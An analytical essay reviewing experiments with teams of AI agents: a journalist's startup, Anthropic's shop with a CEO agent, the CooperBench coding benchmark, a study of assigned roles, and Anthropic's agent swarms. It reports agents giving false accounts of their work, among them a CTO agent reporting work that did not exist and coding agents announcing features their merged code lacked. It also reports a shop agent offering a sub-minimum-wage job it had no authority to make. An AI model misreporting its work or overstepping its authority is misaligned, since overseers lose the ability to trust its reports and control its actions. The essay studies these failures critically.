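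All of this is one journalist's account of a single company that he built himself. The calls are edited, and the season's trailer, Shell Game's *Season 2 Is Coming!* (2025), plays a shorter cut of what is evidently the same conversation with Ash. Ratliff also had a reason to favor the failures. Before Kyle appeared on *Pioneers of AI*, Ratliff hoped it would not mess up but admitted that, for the story's sake, he partly hoped it would. The recording is good evidence that Ash made a false report, but it doesn't show how often a CTO agent would do so in a company whose founder wasn't looking for a story.

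### A CEO for Anthropic's shopkeeper

Anthropic ran its shop with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. At first, one agent ran the whole business. This agent, Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius moved to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and got better tools and a boss called Seymour Cash.

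Anthropic wanted the CEO, Seymour Cash, to press Claudius to perform and to stop it from handing out discounts and free items indiscriminately. Seymour Cash had a tool for setting objectives, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in their shared Slack channel. In one message, Seymour Cash praises a day's revenue of $408.75, sets a target of $15,000 for the quarter, requires CEO approval for every financial decision, and rules out any price with a margin under 50%. The message also gives the amount still to earn as $12,287.25, although its own figures give $12,350.80.

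After Seymour Cash arrived as CEO, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. The CEO denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

A discount gives up part of the price, whereas the refunds and credits, Anthropic notes, gave up all of it. The number of discounts alone therefore doesn't show whether the CEO was a strict manager. Anthropic does not report how much money the business gave up in each form, so the total could have risen or fallen. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money in spite of its CEO.

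Seymour Cash also failed to catch bad ideas. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The CEO called the price lock "brilliant", and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. On some nights the two agents talked for hours about "eternal transcendence". In one of these messages, an agent celebrated $527 in revenue and an infinite pipeline across four continents, although the business had shops on only two, in San Francisco, New York and London.

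Claudius appealed to the CEO's title when it was in trouble. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When another employee objected that it had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the CEO would have had to approve the offer anyway. It was also confused about who the CEO was. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, an employee persuaded Claudius that his colleagues had all voted for "Big Dawg", then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", after the person who had suggested it. Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual CEO, and the project's overseers had to step in.

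### Better tools and required procedures

By Anthropic's account, the shop gained much more from a rule about price and delivery quotes. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic then prompted it to check both with its research tools before replying. Its prices rose, its delivery times got longer, and both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes with the most impact and attributes some of the benefit to the tools. Claudius could now compare suppliers in a web browser, and its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered anything.

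These changes would understandably do more than a manager. A shopkeeper that can see what it paid for an item is less likely to sell it at a loss by mistake, and one that collects the money first is less exposed to customers who never pay. Requiring the CEO's approval only passed Claudius's decision to a second agent that ran on the same underlying model and had much the same tendency to please. Anthropic makes this point too, and adds that the job needed a better-calibrated CEO.

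The evidence for this ranking is mostly the judgment of the people who ran the shop. They changed the models, tools, prompts and staff over the same months, and never tested the new tools without Seymour Cash. The customers also changed, as Anthropic's employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. By the end, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the procedures, the newer models or the change in customers, though the refunds suggest that the CEO contributed little. Humans still stocked the shelves, made the deliveries and got the agents out of trouble with customers.

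In the *Clearer Thinking* interview, Ratliff points out that Anthropic has not published the full prompts, and that a few words in a prompt can push agents toward philosophical talk. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the overnight conversation came from the model's own tendencies. The same doubt applies to Seymour Cash's leniency, but less to the counts of refunds and credits, which record what the agent did regardless of why.

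One new title in the shop does seem to have worked. Clothius, an agent that made custom merchandise, had its own tools for designing and ordering products. Many of its products made a decent profit. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, which became easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine. Anthropic thinks the clear separation of roles helped, because Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. This was closer to a division of labor than the CEO's post was, since Clothius and Claudius sold different things. It is not known whether the shop would have earned less if Claudius had held both sets of tools.

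### Ash and Seymour Cash compared

Ash reported work that had not happened, which anyone could have discovered by looking for the back end. Seymour Cash's failure is harder to detect from a log of its actions, because it set targets, answered requests and turned some of them down, as a busy manager would. To see the problem, an observer has to know what Anthropic wanted the CEO to prevent and then count the approvals, refunds and credits as well as the discounts.

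The remedies differed for the same reason. Ash couldn't do a CTO's work until it was given the means, and then it produced an app. Seymour Cash had the authority and tools it needed from the start, and used them to be generous to customers. Anthropic stopped the nightly conversations with firmer prompts, but it got realistic prices by making Claudius look them up.

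## CooperBench: promises between two coding agents

HurumoAI and Anthropic's shop each ran once, so neither shows how often an agent's report would be false if the same situation recurred. Researchers can repeat a coding task as often as they like and use automatic tests to check whether the code works. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent built one part of a program and knew about the other part only from what its partner told it.

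### Two features and one merge

The tasks come from 12 open-source code libraries, among them the image library Pillow and the template engine Jinja. Each task combines two features, which are small additions or fixes to a library. In the benchmark's solutions, a feature takes about 52 changed lines on average. Each agent receives the description of one feature and can't see the other description. It works on its own copy of the code in a separate workspace and can message its partner at any time. Each message appears in the partner's next prompt.

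When both agents have finished, git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, tries to merge their changes into one copy. If both changed the same lines, git reports a conflict. The evaluation then tries keeping both versions of those lines, and after that it uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. A pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. The features overlap by design, and in 77% of the tasks the benchmark's own solutions to the two features conflict. CooperBench also includes a joint solution for each group of features to show that they are compatible.

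GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 28% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs on 26%, which CooperBench rounds to 25%. When a single agent built both features, the same models succeeded on 48% and 47%, so pairs succeeded a little over half as often. Three other models also did worse in pairs, though the weakest succeeded on only 6% alone, so its score could not fall far. The gap between pairs and single agents was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

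The single agent had the advantage of reading both descriptions, seeing all of its own code and needing no merge. The gap measures the whole effect of splitting the work between agents that can't see each other's files, and broken promises account for only part of it.

### What the messages changed

CooperBench also tested the pairs without the messaging tool, and success rates didn't change significantly for any of the five models. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of the tasks with or without it. When agents had the tool, they spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which were split about equally between plans, questions and updates.

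The messages did help agents avoid conflicting changes. Counting only successes with git's ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs completed 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. The advantage disappeared once the evaluation tried the more forgiving merges, because these allowed many of the pairs without messages to succeed. Messages might have been worthwhile on a project that didn't use those merges.

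Khatua and colleagues had a language model search the conversations for repetition, unanswered questions and false claims. It found false claims in at most 7% of any tested model's conversations. However, it read only the messages, and it needed two quotations that proved the error, such as a claim and a later contradiction. It would have missed a false report of finished work that nobody contradicted, which can only be caught by checking the code.

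### The missing check at lines 100–104

In one failed task, an agent told its partner that it would add a bypass check at lines 100–104 of a file, and that the check "happens FIRST in get()", meaning before anything else in that function. This is a commitment in the strict sense because it specifies the work and the place. The agent later announced that the implementation was complete, with a tick beside "Added bypass() context manager method", but the bypass code was missing after the merge.

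The partner had no way to notice, because it could open only its own copy of the file, where lines 100–104 would lack the check whether or not the first agent had written it. The first agent could have pasted the new lines into a message but did not. Pasted lines would still have been weaker evidence than the file itself, because an agent can paste code it never saved.

Khatua and colleagues classify the case as a failure to follow through, but the messages they print are consistent with other explanations. The agent had promised a check inside get() but marked a bypass() method as done, so it may have written the method and forgotten the check. The code was also missing from the *merged* file, but the agent may still have written it. In another of their examples, git merged two sets of changes without reporting a conflict, and one agent's functions were gone because its partner had rewritten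 the class around them. An observer needs the agent's own patch, the file of changes it submitted, to tell whether the agent never kept its promise or the merge undid its work.

In a second example, an agent promised to add two parameters, fallback_processor and max_batch_size, to a constructor, the function that sets up a new object. It then reported that it had added "BOTH" at line 26. The merged constructor had only fallback_processor, and the tests failed when they used max_batch_size.

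### Counting the causes of failure

To find out why pairs failed, CooperBench examines 50 failed runs by hand, comparing the agents' conversations with the merged code. It attributes 42% of the failures to *expectation*, where one agent had clearly said what it was doing and its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. It attributes another 32% to *commitment*, where an agent did not do what it had promised, and 26% to *communication*, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

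In CooperBench's example of an expectation failure, one agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where it would insert the code. The merge still failed, because the first agent had worked as though its partner's code would not be there. CooperBench suggests that training may contribute to this, because models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, and an agent in a separate workspace has to accept many such claims. If so, telling agents to trust each other more would be a poor remedy, since the partner in the bypass case trusted a report and built on code that was missing.

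The percentages are rough. Commitment failures made up 16 of the 50 runs, and even if the sample was random, the true share could be from about 21% to 46%, so expectation may not be a more common cause than commitment.

CooperBench also records *symptoms*, the ways in which failures appeared in the merged code. Its ten categories were developed by reading runs, and GPT-5 then applied them to every failed run of all five models. In 33.2% of the failures, both agents had built the same thing, and in 29.7% they had made incompatible design decisions. Broken commitments made up only 3.7%, and claims the partner could not check made up 4.3%.

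Commitment explains 32% of the failures by one count and 3.7% by the other, partly because the definitions differ. If an agent promises to leave a function alone and then rewrites it, the symptom may be duplicated work even though the cause is a broken promise. But Khatua and colleagues say that commitment failures lead to broken promises and uncheckable claims, and those two symptoms add up to only 8%. Either many broken promises appeared as other symptoms, or the human readers applied the term "commitment" more broadly than GPT-5 did.

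Human experts labelled 50 runs independently of GPT-5 and agreed with it on 48, which is reassuring about the common symptoms. But broken commitments matter most here, and at a rate of 3.7%, a sample of 50 would contain only about two. The check is therefore very weak evidence of how accurately GPT-5 labels them.

Both counts are shares of failed runs, so neither gives the rate at which agents break promises. Agents in successful runs may also have broken promises without causing a failure. The rubric for symptoms requires evidence from the conversation, so if an agent said nothing and botched its assigned feature, the failure counts as bad coding. Calculating a rate would require a list of every promise, kept or not, like the tallies of accepted requests that AI Digest keeps for the Village's agents.

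### Splits that worked

Some pairs did divide the work well. In a task from Click, a library for command-line programs, one agent took on multi-file editing and asked its partner to build the other feature and stay away from the code that launches the editor. The partner agreed to avoid that code and said where it would work instead. CooperBench treats this mutual confirmation as the sign of a successful split, because a partner can miss or misread a one-sided announcement.

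Exact boundaries also helped. In a task from the library LlamaIndex, one agent claimed lines 68–84 of a file, and its partner promised to leave them alone and insert its own function after line 84. In another task, an agent proposed two complete ways of dividing the work, including who would write each import statement, and its partner only had to choose one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 spent the largest share of their steps on messages, and the messaging tool reduced merge conflicts more for them than for models that messaged less. They were also the best two of the five models at coding alone, so some of this difference may reflect ability rather than how much they messaged. Fewer conflicts did not mean more successes, as the runs without messages showed.

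These habits were partly prompted, although Khatua and colleagues describe them as emerging without prompting. Their prompt told every agent to share its approach early, to give exact files and line numbers, and to divide shared files into sections that don't overlap. The agents may still have come up with the confirmations themselves. Khatua and colleagues also found the patterns by reading successful runs, where they were rare. To say how much the patterns helped, they would need to know how often the same patterns occurred in failed runs. The agent that promised a check at lines 100–104, for example, had also given an exact location.

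These splits were real and the result depended on them, but they ended with the task. That makes them closer to what Gordon calls task allocation than to a lasting division of labor.

### Where to edit and what to build

A task from Jinja shows how agents can agree on every line number and still fail. Jinja's groupby filter sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One agent had to add a case_sensitive option, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city. Its partner had to add a reverse option, which puts the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the function's signature, the list of inputs at the top of the function, so both agents had to edit the same code.

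The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, nearly all about where each would edit. The first agent would edit lines 1161–1230, and its partner would wait, then add its own option directly after the first agent's. The first agent also mentioned that case_sensitive should be off by default, to match Jinja's existing sort filter, but the partner never confirmed this. To avoid a conflict, the partner put both options in its own patch. In its closing message, it described case_sensitive as on by default, and neither agent noticed the discrepancy.

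CooperBench calls the first kind of agreement spatial and the second semantic. According to the paper, one sentence giving the exact default and asking the partner to copy it would have prevented the failure. The prompt may have steered the agents toward location, because much of it dealt with line ranges and little with behavior.

In other cases the agents agreed on what to build, but the merged code didn't match the agreement. Two agents adding steps to the same image-loading function agreed that it should first correct an image's rotation, then crop it. Git merged their patches without a conflict, but the result lacked the rotation step. Models newer than those of 2025 still failed this way. When the benchmark's maintainers ran 50 tasks with two-agent teams of GPT-5.5, CooperBench (2026) traced 22 failures, most of the total, to merges without a conflict. In some of them, both agents had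 written the same helper function in different ways.

Keeping one's word does not guarantee a good result either. In an exchange reprinted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an agent told its partner not to add a piece of code that it was already writing itself, because the two versions would conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that piece, and it did. Its version was wrong, survived the merge and failed the tests. Because the partner did what it said it would, comparing its words with its actions would not reveal the problem. Hao Zhu, one of the benchmark's lead authors, told Stanford HAI that he had expected agents able to speak English to coordinate more closely, but their fluency often hid the failures.

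### Shared code, newer models and human pairs

Khatua and colleagues conclude that the models lack social intelligence. The separate workspaces offer a simpler explanation, since an agent can't check a promise about a file it can't open. The benchmark's maintainers later tested this with GPT-5.5 by letting the agents in some pairs see each other's code. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* covers 50 tasks on Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, and CooperBench (2026) extends the comparison to the full set of tasks and to a simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

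| Arrangement | Codex, 50 tasks | Codex, full set | mini-SWE-agent, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 13 | – | – |
| One agent, both features | 24 | 56% | 28 |
| Two agents with shared git | 28 | 51% | 20 of 48 |
| Lead and member with a task list and shared folder | 31 | 61% | 29 |

With messages alone, GPT-5.5 pairs again did about half as well as one agent. Letting them see each other's code through shared git closed the gap on the 50 tasks, which suggests that isolation caused much of it. But each figure comes from one run, and the maintainers estimate the noise at about seven percentage points either way. In another run on the same 50 tasks, the single agent passed 27 and the pairs with shared git passed 25, reversing the earlier order. Pairs with shared git also did slightly worse than one agent on the full set.

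Sharing code through git introduced a new kind of failure. In 32% of the full-set tasks, the two agents with shared git submitted identical patches. According to CooperBench, these pairs had copied from each other until only one feature's solution was left. Overall, 72% of the failures with shared git came from merged code too broken to run any tests.

The lead and member arrangement comes close to testing whether titles matter. When the maintainers removed the shared folder but kept the titles, the teams passed 15 tasks instead of 31, hardly more than the pairs that had only messages. Without the task list they passed 20, and without a formal protocol for requests and replies they passed 35. With the folder and list available, the lead did act as a lead. In every task of the full-set run, it kept working after the member had finished, typically for about two minutes, to combine the two features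 and rerun the tests. The maintainers never removed the titles themselves, so it remains unclear whether two equal agents with the same folder and list would have done as well. On mini-SWE-agent, any advantage of the team over one agent was within the noise.

In the version of their paper for the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while pairs of agents solved three. Separate workspaces therefore make promises hard to check, but they don't make failure inevitable. Weak coding can't be the whole explanation either, because pairs of the best models failed about half of the tasks in which each agent could build its own feature when working alone. The October version adds trouble with version-control tools such as git to the list of failures. It also treats broken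 commitments and wrong expectations as one category, which seems sensible given how hard it was to separate them in 50 runs.

Pairs may also do better when software enforces their agreements. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents propose rules for working together and software enforces the ones they adopt, for instance by holding back a change until another agent has reviewed it. On 47 tasks from the benchmark, all run with the same model, a single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved fewer, and a pair using Relic solved 28. The Relic pair differed from the ordinary pair in other ways too, such as how agents chose their next action, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement.

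Du and colleagues also set aside 183 of the 652 tasks, more than a quarter of the benchmark, as broken, so the published success rates are probably too low. The comparison between one agent and two may not change if both failed the broken tasks equally often.

In *CooperAgents* (2026), CooperBench's maintainers tried a smaller remedy. Two GPT-5.5 agents worked one after the other, and the second started from the first one's finished code. The first agent also had to leave a short program that checked its feature, so that its partner could test whether the feature worked. The second agent had to keep that check passing. On 14 tasks where the second agent had often broken the first one's work, the number of successes rose from 5 to 8. On another 14, where that had not happened, it went from 9 to 8. The maintainers had designed the check after studying the failures in the first group, so the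 gain there is only a hopeful sign.

Du and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison between rules that agents can read and rules that software enforces, though they used their own programming tasks rather than CooperBench. They tested rules that earlier teams had adopted on new agents, all running GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents' code behaved correctly in 25.4% of checks without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software enforced the same rules.

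## Assigned roles under test: a three-agent team and Anthropic's swarms

CooperBench's maintainers never removed the titles of lead and member from their teams. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared a team that had roles with one that had none. The team without roles had the same agents, turn order and limit on model calls, but the text that told each agent its role was deleted. The paper also measured the agents' work separately from the team's results, since a team can keep to its roles without getting better results.

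### A planner, an executor and a reviewer

The team follows a common design in which a Planner breaks a problem into steps, an Executor works through them to an answer, and a Reviewer looks for mistakes. The same model plays all three agents. Yang and colleagues used three models whose weights anyone can download: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google's gemma-4-31B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the problems came from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The first two models attempted 1,600 of them and Llama attempted 400.

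A cycle is one pass through the three agents, and a team gets at most six cycles per problem. At the end of each cycle, the Reviewer decides whether to approve the current answer. If it approves, the scaffold submits the answer to an evaluator, another model that has the correct answer in its prompt. The evaluator returns either a pass, which ends the run, or a fail with a hint about how to fix the answer. If the Reviewer doesn't approve, the scaffold doesn't submit the answer, and the agents start the next cycle with only their own discussion to guide them.

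Yang and colleagues then changed this organization in two opposite ways. In the role-free team, all three agents get the same instructions to continue work on a problem they are solving together. Each agent is also asked to give its current best answer and tag it as ready or not, and the third agent's tag decides whether the team submits. They ran this team both with and without the evaluator's feedback. In the enforced team, the roles stay and the scaffold accepts only messages in a fixed format. The Planner's format has no field for an answer, and the Reviewer can pass on the Executor's answer but can't write its own.

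### Functional collapse

Without assigned roles, three copies of one model may each solve the whole problem in turn. Yang and colleagues call this *functional collapse* and count it whenever all three agents state their own final answer in the first cycle. Across the models, the rate of collapse was at most 0.120 with roles and at least 0.846 without them. The table uses the role-free team that gets no feedback, which works exactly like the role-free team with feedback until the first verdict.

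| Model | Planner states an answer (roles / no roles) | All three state an answer (roles / no roles) | First submitted answer correct (roles / no roles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 0% / 98% | 0% / 98% | 80.2% / 80.2% |
| gpt-oss | 18% / 90% | 12% / 85% | 71.3% / 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | 0% / 89% | 0% / 87% | 30.8% / 31.6% |

The assigned roles clearly changed what the agents did, but nearly all of the change came from the Planner. The Executor's job is to state an answer, and it did so in over 90% of first cycles with or without roles. Even with roles, the Reviewer stated an answer in 49% to 82% of first cycles, probably because an agent that approves an answer tends to repeat it. The difference between a team and three agents working alone therefore came mostly from one rule in the Planner's prompt, which told it not to give a final answer.

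The role-free prompt asks every agent for an answer, so an agent that gives one is only following instructions, which weakens the measure. The rates also depend on what counts as stating an answer. Under the loosest definition, which counts any "therefore", the collapse rate with roles rose to between 33% and 89%, but it was still lower than without roles for every model.

The numbers in the agents' messages are better evidence that the work itself changed. Without roles, the Planner's and the Executor's messages shared many numbers, which suggests that the Executor was redoing the Planner's calculations. With roles, this overlap was only about a third as large for gemma-4 and Llama, after subtracting the overlap found between messages about unrelated problems. The comparison doesn't work for gpt-oss, because a logging fault lost most of its written reasoning in the runs without roles. Yang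 and colleagues also had a labelling model judge a sample of first cycles. It found a division of labor in every sampled cycle with roles and in few or none without them, but it could guess whether a team had roles.

This specialization did not improve the first answer. Accuracy was the same with and without roles for gemma-4, about the same for Llama, and five percentage points higher without roles for gpt-oss. When one model plays every part, the Planner's plan adds no knowledge that the Executor lacks. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that gpt-oss gained from the duplicated work because its answers vary between attempts, so three full attempts gave it more chances to find the right one.

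### The Reviewer's approval

The teams differed much more in how often they corrected a wrong first answer. Yang and colleagues define *recovery* as the share of runs with a wrong first answer that still end with a correct one. With gemma-4 on the mathematics problems, the team with roles recovered in 22% of such runs and the role-free team with feedback in 61%. As a result, final accuracy was 84.6% with roles and 92.1% without. Of the 236 problems that both teams first got wrong, 89 were recovered only by the role-free team and 4 only by the team with roles.

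The role-free team did better largely because it submitted answers to the evaluator more often. In runs that began with a wrong answer, it submitted 3.20 answers on average, compared with 1.27 for the team with roles. In 84 of gemma-4's 316 failed runs with roles, the Reviewer approved nothing in six cycles. In those runs, the team got no feedback, and the evaluator graded whatever answer the team had at the end. Llama's Reviewer was stricter and approved nothing in 205 of 276 failed runs with roles.

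The Reviewer's prompt explains part of this, since it forbade approval in any cycle that had just received a fail. But that rule applied to only 19% of the times gemma-4's Reviewer declined. In later cycles, when it was free to approve, it still declined three times out of four, whereas the role-free team's third agent declined 4% of the time. Yang and colleagues think an agent told to criticize will look for flaws. Seymour Cash, the CEO agent in Anthropic's shop, had failed at its job by approving too much, whereas the Reviewer did what its title suggests and hurt its team by doing so. In 12 of the 236 problems that both teams first got wrong, the team with roles ended the run with a correct answer that it had never submitted, which counted as a failure.

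To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues left the role prompts unchanged but had the scaffold submit the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. They ran this once, with gemma-4 on 400 problems. Recovery rose from 0.198 to 0.613 and final accuracy from 81.8% to 91.0%. The Reviewer was no more lenient than before and approved only about one answer per failed run. But the team received 4.20 verdicts per failed run instead of 1.44, and each fail verdict came with a hint from an evaluator that had the solution. The role-free team did about as well on the same problems. Of the 70 that both teams first got wrong, each recovered 7 that the other did not.

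The forced team's first answers were right about as often as the ordinary team's, 76.8% against 77.3%. The forced team submitted its first answer after one cycle, while the ordinary team often discussed its answer further before submitting it. The Reviewer's extra rounds of criticism therefore did not visibly improve accuracy, at least on these problems and with this model.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the role-free team made better use of each verdict. When they cut its runs short so that both teams had the same number of verdicts on each problem, the difference in recovery nearly disappeared (0.9 percentage points in favor of roles, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +3.3). Much of this agreement is built into the method, because the two teams tie automatically whenever the team with roles got only one verdict and the shortened role-free run therefore had no second chance either.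 This happened on 141 of gemma-4's 236 problems. Counting correct answers that teams held but never submitted would put the team with roles ahead by 2.9 points. There is therefore no sign that agents without roles learned more from each verdict, but the test is too coarse to show that they learned the same amount.

The same experiment shows how easily a test of roles can mislead. In many systems, feedback reaches an agent through a slot in its role prompt, so deleting the prompt also deletes the feedback. With gemma-4, the role-free team without feedback kept a single answer through 84.5% of its failed runs and recovered in only 5% of them. Compared with that team, the team with roles looks four times as good at repairing mistakes. But when both teams could see the feedback, the role-free team was better at repairing them.

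Whether the finding applies elsewhere depends mainly on the evaluator. This one had the correct answer and the team could consult it without penalty, so the team that consulted it most had an advantage. The AI Village agents that emailed charities had no such evaluator, and each bad submission sent a false claim to a stranger. A strict reviewer would have been more useful there. Yang and colleagues also say that strict review is more useful where evaluation is expensive or unreliable.

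The experiment was also limited to text problems in mathematics and science, and the evaluator, gpt-oss, was one of the models under test. At most 2.3% of its failing verdicts contained the correct answer word for word, but nobody checked for partial hints. The comparison with feedback and the forced run came after the main experiment, so Yang and colleagues call them exploratory. On SciBench, a set of 574 college science problems, gemma-4 again recovered more often without roles (42% against 25%). The gap was smaller, as one would expect, because the Reviewer there approved at least one answer in nearly every run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the role-free runs on SciBench, the difference in recovery fell just short of statistical significance.

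In an earlier batch of runs, a single gemma-4 agent solved 86.9% of the same mathematics problems, slightly more than the team with roles, using fewer than half as many model calls. With gpt-oss, the results were too close to tell whether the single agent or the team with roles did better.

### Roles built into the message format

The Planner's rule against answering was only text, which a model may ignore. In the enforced team, the scaffold makes the rule impossible to break, and the Planner never stated a final answer in a first cycle, whichever model was used. Yang and colleagues had expected the Planner to stop calculating as well. It still calculated, because the format can't prevent calculations inside the plan, even though it has no field for an answer. If the problem asks for the sum of the first hundred odd numbers, a plan might read "the sum of the first n odd numbers is n squared,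 so square 100". This plan doesn't state the answer, but it leaves only one multiplication to do.

The labelling model classified 7% to 19% of the enforced team's first cycles as having no real division of labor. Checking only the type of each message would have missed these cases, because the Planner always sent a plan and the Executor always sent the answer.

Enforcement also made the Reviewer approve more often, though Yang and colleagues don't establish why. With Llama, the Reviewer's approvals rose from 0.32 to 1.84 per failed run, and the team's recovery rate rose from 1.4% to 13.9%. Teams using the other two models also recovered somewhat more often, but the increases were too small to rule out chance.

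Despite these gains, enforcement did not improve the final score. When an agent sends a message in the wrong format, the scaffold makes it try again, and after too many attempts the run ends. Between 8% (gemma-4) and 17% (Llama) of the enforced runs never finished, compared with at most 2.5% under any other arrangement. With unfinished runs counted as wrong, as Yang and colleagues had decided in advance, enforcement lowered gemma-4's accuracy by about two points and made no clear difference to the others. All three models seem to gain when unfinished runs are excluded, but that comparison leaves out the runs that enforcement caused to fail.

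Gemma-4 also lost accuracy because the enforced Executor received only the plan and the problem, without the team's earlier discussion. When Yang and colleagues restored the discussion and kept the formats, gemma-4's accuracy rose by 4.5 points, while gpt-oss showed no clear change. Du and colleagues had better results when software enforced the rules that teams of coding agents had adopted. Those rules governed steps such as review, which an agent can take without fitting all of its output into a fixed format.

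### Swarms that built a game

Assigned roles might be more useful in a larger team, since three agents can easily keep track of one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository.

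Anthropic tried three prompts. In the baseline, it told the agents to form teams and work together. In the second, it prescribed the kinds of team they should form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the third, it made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from the CEO. The choice of prompt made little difference. The games were bad in all three cases, with baffling interfaces and a pace that did not suit human players. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games and says the models still need a lot of human direction.

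This is weaker evidence against roles than it may seem. If every game is bad, comparing the games may not show whether one prompt organized the work better than the others. Anthropic also reports its two measures of coordination only as averages over all three prompts. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the CEO handed out assignments, whether the other agents carried them out, or whether the play testers played the game.

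The prompt with prescribed teams also let the agents choose which team to join, and identical agents tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents built on one model started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another swarm, Anthropic asked each agent to build something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have used their messages to spread out over different projects, but they didn't. Agents like these might crowd into one team and leave another empty. Assigning specific jobs to individual agents avoids this problem, but the CEO prompt did that for only one agent in the swarm.

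The swarms did differ by model. The first of Anthropic's two measures is the share of pull requests (proposed sets of changes to the shared code) that the swarm merged. For the oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, this share fell steeply as the swarm grew from 10 agents to 80. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Agents edited the same files, often made conflicting changes, and then abandoned those changes. The newer models merged most of their pull requests.

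The second measure, code sharing, concerns how much the agents worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a proportion *p* of a file, other agents wrote the remaining 1 − *p*. Anthropic averages this remainder over the agent's files and gives more weight to files of which the agent wrote more:

code sharing = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ *p*

For example, an agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another has a score of (0 + 0.16) / 1.2, or about 0.13. The score is zero if the agent worked only on files no one else touched, and near one if it mostly made small contributions to other agents' files.

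In swarms of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the median agent kept very high ownership of its files. These swarms merged their code successfully, but Anthropic points out that they did so by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high proportion of merged code with relatively high file sharing, which was still low in absolute terms. By Anthropic's account, how the agents worked together depended more on the model than on the roles in the prompt.

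Two agents that own separate files may still do the same kind of work, just as two agents in the lecture team might each email half of the clubs. Labeling agents by the files they own could therefore suggest a division of labor that doesn't exist. The measure also doesn't show whether one agent's file needed another's to run. Nor does a high share of merged code prove that the work was useful, since the newer models' games were as poor as the rest.

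### Specialization in the bug-finding swarm

Anthropic says the agents in one swarm specialized, although nobody had assigned them roles. It gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents could coordinate on a forum and had to review one another's findings. A separate agent, the arbiter, then decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

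With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text in which a model's output is measured. Independent agents of the same model, each assigned to a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The swarm found roughly ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found three. But about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within those directories, the swarm found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable there. Much of the swarm's advantage seems to have come from its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find.

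Anthropic writes that the swarm's agents "learned to specialize in particular types of vulnerability discovery" and built tools for themselves. This is the only published evidence for specialization. Anthropic doesn't report how many flaws of each type each agent found, or whether it based the observation on the flaws, the tools or the agents' forum posts. If it relied on the posts, it may be repeating roles that the agents declared. An agent could have announced that it would concentrate on memory errors, just as o3 announced that it would find a venue.

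Even the record of findings could make agents look specialized by chance. The 266 flaws average about six per agent. If every agent found exactly six, flaws came in five equally common types, and no agent had a specialty, each agent would still have about an 8% chance of finding at least four flaws of one type. Three or four of the 45 agents would then look like specialists by luck. A convincing test would compare the agents with this baseline and check whether those that favored one type early in the run still did so later. An agent that had built a tool for one type of flaw might well pass, since the tool would keep finding flaws of that type.

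Even if the agents did specialize, the swarm's result may not have depended on it. Anthropic notes that these agents didn't rely directly on one another's work, so a flaw that one agent missed didn't harm another agent's search. The swarm and the independent agents found only 12 flaws in common, which shows that the two methods covered different ground, but the swarm also chose where to search. To isolate the effect of specialization, Anthropic would have to give both groups the same code to search and keep the agents in one swarm from specializing. Its prediction that such specialization will eventually beat uncoordinated searching may prove right, but this experiment does little to support it.

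### When an assigned role makes a difference

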